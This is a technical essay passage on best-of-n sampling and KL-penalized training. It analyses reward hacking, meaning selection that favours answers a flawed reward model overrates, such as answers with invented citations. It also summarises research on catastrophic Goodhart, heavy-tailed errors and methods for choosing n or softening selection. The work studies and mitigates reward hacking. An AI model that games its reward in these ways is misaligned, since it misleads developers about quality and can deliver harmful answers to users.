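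Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used PPO to minimize KL(q ‖ b). Apart from repeated answers, this is equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with log u as the reward. They trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They pooled the trained models and looked for those that no other trained model beat on both performance and KL divergence. They did this once with win rate as the measure of performance and once with average reward. Their method produced 50% of these models in each comparison, while ordinary PPO produced 4% in one and 33% in the other. Exact best-of-n still did better than every trained model.

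The same algorithm can therefore waste much less KL divergence with a different reward, probably because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of the rewards and log u doesn't depend on that scale. But Amini and colleagues ran ordinary PPO with a software library's default settings, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a mixture of both directions of the KL divergence. Its practical version compares one answer from the model with two from a slightly older copy at each training step. An answer that scores below both receives a reward of −log 16, and any other answer receives 0. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals the log of its quantile, 1/2.

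When the team trained Gemma 7B in this way, BOND achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than any of their four runs with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The REINFORCE runs optimized the raw reward, for which the tilted policy is the best possible, so they must have fallen short of their optimum. The team also found that updating the older copy gradually, instead of every 50 steps, made the KL divergence significantly lower without changing the reward.

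These experiments support the view that much of the extra KL divergence in reinforcement learning is avoidable, but they don't establish that a trained policy can gain as much reward as best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Amini and colleagues found a remaining gap between their models and exact best-of-n, and the Gemma comparison has no best-of-n curve. The BoNBoN models imitated best-of-8, at about 1.2 nats, so their results provide little evidence about the 6 to 10 nats at which Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. The imitation error would have to stay small over a much larger change in the model at those distances, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

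## Whether a small n prevents reward hacking

A small n keeps best-of-n close to the reference policy, but a small KL divergence alone doesn't rule out significant harm. The risk depends on which answers the reward model ranks highest.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores these answers above all others but ranks the rest correctly. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the n draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

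To measure the damage, we set an ordinary answer's gold reward to its quantile, between 0 and 1, and a bad answer's to −9. The true win rate in the table is the win rate against the reference policy when the gold reward decides each comparison.

| n | KL formula in nats | Bad answer returned | True win rate | Average gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 90.0% | 0.81 |
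| 31 | 2.47 | 3.1% | 93.9% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 89.6% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 36.8% | −5.32 |

If the top-ranked answers are brilliant instead of bad, best-of-1,000 returns a brilliant answer 63% of the time, and the KL divergence is the same.

A small n limits the damage from a rare fault, since the pointwise bound keeps the chance of a bad answer below n times 0.001. But even best-of-10 makes bad answers about ten times as common, so a service that handles a million queries would give about 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. Whether the better ordinary answers are worth that depends on how bad the bad ones are. If the bad answers had a gold reward of −999 instead of −9, any n above 1 would lower the average gold reward.

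### Heavy-tailed errors

In this example, one kind of error outweighs every difference in quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study when this happens more generally. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and ask how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

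e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

For example, if P(X > x) = 1/x³, a value above 20 is 1/8 as likely as a value above 10. With a light tail such as P(X > x) = e^(−x), it is only about 1/22,000 as likely.

The first theorem is about how much reward a small KL divergence allows. The policy is changed so that its reward exceeds a very high threshold slightly more often, while everything else stays in proportion. The table applies this change to the two tails above.

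| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL with tail 1/x³ | KL with tail e^(−x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

Each change raises the average reward by about 15 points for the heavy tail and 10 for the light one. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for this gain falls toward zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 10 nats with the light one.

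If the gold reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average gold reward. A KL penalty therefore can't rule out a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement, which the researchers call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence without limit. They also prove that the optimal policy's average gold reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and that the gold reward has no upper limit.

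These theorems cover policies that maximize a KL-penalized reward, and best-of-n can't produce the policies in the table at such small divergences. The first heavy-tailed policy makes the extreme answers ten million times as likely. To do that, best-of-n would need n to be at least ten million, and the formula then gives a divergence of 15 nats instead of 0.15.

Heavy tails can still harm best-of-n for a different reason. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that draws answers until the proxy reward, the sum of quality and error, exceeds a threshold. If a heavy-tailed error is independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. An extremely high proxy reward then most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer. If the error's tail shrinks faster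 than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

Best-of-n keeps the highest of n draws and has no fixed threshold, but it behaves similarly in the simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026), which go up to n = 512. The gold reward kept rising with Gaussian errors and leveled off with errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. The simulations also used Student's t-distributions, which are bell-shaped but have heavier tails than a Gaussian, especially when their degrees of freedom parameter is small. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the gold reward rose and then fell. With 30, it never fell within the range tested, although the theory predicts that it eventually must. Steady improvement up to n = 512 therefore doesn't establish that a larger n is safe.

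Under these assumptions, heavy tails undo the benefit of selection but don't make the answers worse than the reference policy's. The answers become worse only if the errors favor bad answers, as they do in the citation example.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately Gaussian for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama texts, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

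Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequences they found had only modest rewards and were extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the team measured the rewards, not the errors, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the researchers warn that future reward models may have heavier tails, particularly if the rewards depend on real-world outcomes such as financial returns.

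Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think that the likeliest explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They construct an example in which quality is a standard Gaussian and the proxy is exact for every answer except those with quality between −1 and 1. For those, it adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better of the mediocre answers pass a high threshold more often, which makes it 1.)

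A developer who trains a model can compress a heavy-tailed reward into a bounded range, and the theorem about small KL divergences then no longer applies. The compression doesn't change which answers best-of-n returns as long as the ranking stays the same, so the tail of the proxy reward isn't enough to determine whether best-of-n is safe.

### What a small average error guarantees

Developers usually know how accurate a reward model is on typical answers, and want to know how large an n that accuracy justifies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive a worst-case guarantee in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assume that the gold and proxy rewards have a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and write ε² for the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π*. The coverage coefficient C of π* is the average, over answers drawn from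 π*, of the ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the reference policy. If C is small, the reference policy already gives π*'s answers fairly often.

Leaving out constant factors, and provided n is large enough compared with C, the average gold reward of best-of-n falls short of π*'s by at most

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε · √n.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of reward hacking, and its form follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If q is the best-of-n policy and p is the reference policy, the average size of the proxy's error under q is at most ε times the square root of the average of (q/p)² under p. Since q/p never exceeds n and averages 1 under p, the average of its square is at most n.

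In the worst case, all the error falls on answers with a total probability of about 1/n. With ε = 0.01, the proxy could be wrong by the full range of the reward on one answer in 10,000 and exact on the rest. If it ranks the wrongly scored answers first, best-of-10,000 returns one of them 63% of the time.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms, and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can't guarantee better in general. The lower limit for any method that samples and scores answers is proportional to ε. ε^(2/3) is more than four times as large as ε when ε = 0.01, and ten times as large when ε = 0.001. A more accurate reward model therefore reduces the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n by a smaller factor than it reduces the lower limit.

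Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower limit. It accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far the proxy reward exceeds a cutoff. A separate parameter controls how strict the selection is, so drawing more answers doesn't make it stricter. The guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as n grows. The ideal value of this parameter depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

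Best-of-n also reaches the ideal rate, up to a logarithm, if π* raises the probability of each answer by at most a moderate factor over the reference policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers are the main example. If 20% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each one five times as likely.

The experiments fit this exception. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on grade-school math problems with four reward models and n = 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with InferenceTimePessimism at the best selection strength they found.

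| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two best. Across all the tasks tested, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The second column also directly tests whether KL divergence measures danger. The formula gives a divergence of 8.0 nats in all four rows, but best-of-n makes the model worse in the first row and much better in the last.

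### The reply about win rates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the verdict against best-of-n depends on what one measures. (Block is an author of both papers.) Reward models are trained on comparisons, which may not determine any true numerical reward. Rescaling the proxy also changes its mean squared error but not the answers best-of-n picks. They therefore use the true win rate against the reference policy as the goal. They define the proxy's pairwise error, δ, as how often it is wrong about which of two reference-policy answers is better. If the two answers tie under the proxy or under the true comparison, but not both, that counts as half an error.

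Suppose first that π* makes no answer more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. With n about M · log(1/δ), the win rate of best-of-n then falls short of π*'s by at most about

n · δ · log(1/δ),

again without constant factors. For other policies, the bound has a second term for the probability that π* gives to answers beyond such a limit. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method that samples and scores answers, and a well-tuned best-of-n matches it up to a logarithmic factor. In their setting, InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than the best method.

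The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other concerns average reward. In the citation example, best-of-n at n = 100 has a true win rate of 89.6%, almost the same as at n = 10, but the average gold reward has dropped from 0.81 to 0.04. The win rate counts a bad answer as one loss, whether it contains a clumsy sentence or instructions that get someone killed. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward. Win rate is a sensible goal for the ordinary quality of summaries or chat answers, but Huang and colleagues' analysis is more relevant to someone who worries about rare, serious harm, because that person needs to know the average harm.

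Neither guarantee justifies a particular n for most real reward models. In the summarization project, the larger reward model disagreed with labelers on 29% of pairs. With δ = 0.29, the expression above exceeds 1 at n = 3, which makes the bound uninformative because no policy's win rate can fall short by more than 1. Part of that disagreement was noise in the labels, but even with δ = 0.01 the expression exceeds 1 at n = 22. In practice best-of-n often works well at much larger n, presumably because real reward models don't make all their mistakes at the top of the ranking. The theorems have to allow for that case, since average accuracy doesn't measure where the mistakes are.

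Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n hacks its reward at large n, even when win rate is the goal. To prevent this, they draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M. For large N, this is a quantilizer. The shortfall in win rate then has a term proportional to M · δ, which doesn't grow with N, and a term of about 1/N, which shrinks as N grows.

This removes the danger of drawing too many answers, but M still has to be small enough. In the citation example with a very large N, the method returns a bad answer 1% of the time for M = 10 and 10% of the time for M = 100. For M = 1,000 it returns only bad answers, because they are exactly the top thousandth. With M fixed, drawing more answers barely improves the result. The researchers expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when people don't need protection against a large n.

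### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, which weights each draw by exp(λr), separates the number of draws from the strength of selection in a different way. Here r is the draw's proxy reward and λ sets the strictness. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and R, the KL divergence of this policy is at most

log( n / (1 + (n−1) · e^(−λR)) ).

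For large n this approaches λR, so with λ = 2 and R = 1 the divergence never exceeds 2 nats. The tilted policy that soft best-of-n approaches makes no answer more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was before selection. The invented citations would then appear in at most 0.74% of answers. Soft selection can therefore limit a rare fault as a small n does, even when it draws many answers, but it gives up some of the gain when the reward model is right.

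Aminian and colleagues tested this with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, the quality of best-of-n answers declined at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

The right softness depends on the reward model, and perhaps on the prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the softness for each prompt from the proxy rewards of the sampled answers. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 2, about 32% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, and if κ is 0.5, only 1% do. They call a large κ a heavy tail, by which they mean that many answers score near a fixed maximum, unlike the rare, enormous values that Kwa and colleagues describe. Their method uses weights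 close to the linear ones of InferenceTimePessimism when κ is large, and close to the exponential ones of soft best-of-n when κ is small.

The experiments compared Best-of-Tails with other methods on math problems, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with n up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved at first and then got worse. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism. However, the estimate of κ is unreliable when n is below about 50, so Best-of-Tails helps least at the values of n that people use most often.

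A more basic limitation is that κ depends only on the proxy rewards. In the citation example, the top-scoring answers are bad in one version and brilliant in the other. If the proxy rewards are the same in both versions, Best-of-Tails selects equally strongly in both, although the first calls for caution and the second for a large n. It can work well on average if crowded scores tend to be unreliable, but it can't detect a fault that doesn't show up in the scores.

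### Choosing n from gold rewards

To tell these two cases apart, a developer needs some gold rewards. Khalaf and colleagues use them in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to find the n at which further selection stops helping. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at proxy quantile u. The average gold reward of best-of-n is the integral of g(u) · n·u^(n−1), and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

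∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates g from a set of answers scored with both rewards and solves this equation numerically. It can also tune the λ of soft best-of-n.

The citation example can be solved by hand. Let the bad answers have probability p and, for now, a gold reward of 0. The average gold reward is then n/(n+1) · (1−p)^(n+1), which is highest when n(n+1) = −1/log(1−p), or approximately at

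n = 1/√p.

If one answer in a thousand has the fault (p = 0.001), the best n is 31. A fault in one answer in a hundred would lower it to about 10, and a fault in one in a million would raise it to about 1,000. If a bad answer has a gold reward of −H, the best n is roughly 1/√(p(1+H)), which is about 10 for p = 0.001 and the gold reward of −9 in the first table.

The n that gives the best answers on average isn't necessarily safe. At n = 31, best-of-n returns a bad answer 3.1% of the time, 31 times as often as the reference policy. The average is highest there only because the other 97% of answers have improved enough to make up for the bad ones. If there is a strict limit on bad answers, it is better to choose n based on that limit. A limit of 0.5%, for example, allows an n of at most 5.

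Khalaf and colleagues tested their approach on 60,000 summaries of one post, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They made the proxy match the gold reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. When this affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more. They also trained proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning either n or λ recovered the peak gold reward in cases where hacking occurred, but it was best not to select when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout.

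*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this idea to several scoring models at once. The method uses a small set of gold-scored answers to set each model's weight, which may be negative if the model tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

Calibration finds a rare fault only if the gold-scored answers include it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented citation, a developer would have to check about 3,000 ordinary answers from the reference policy. Checking the answers that best-of-10 returns still takes about 3,000 draws but only about 300 judgments, because the reward model has already selected the answers it overrates. The check has to use the same n the developer plans to use. It also has to use prompts like those real users will send, since a reward model may be reliable on one kind of prompt and rank the worst answers first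 on another.
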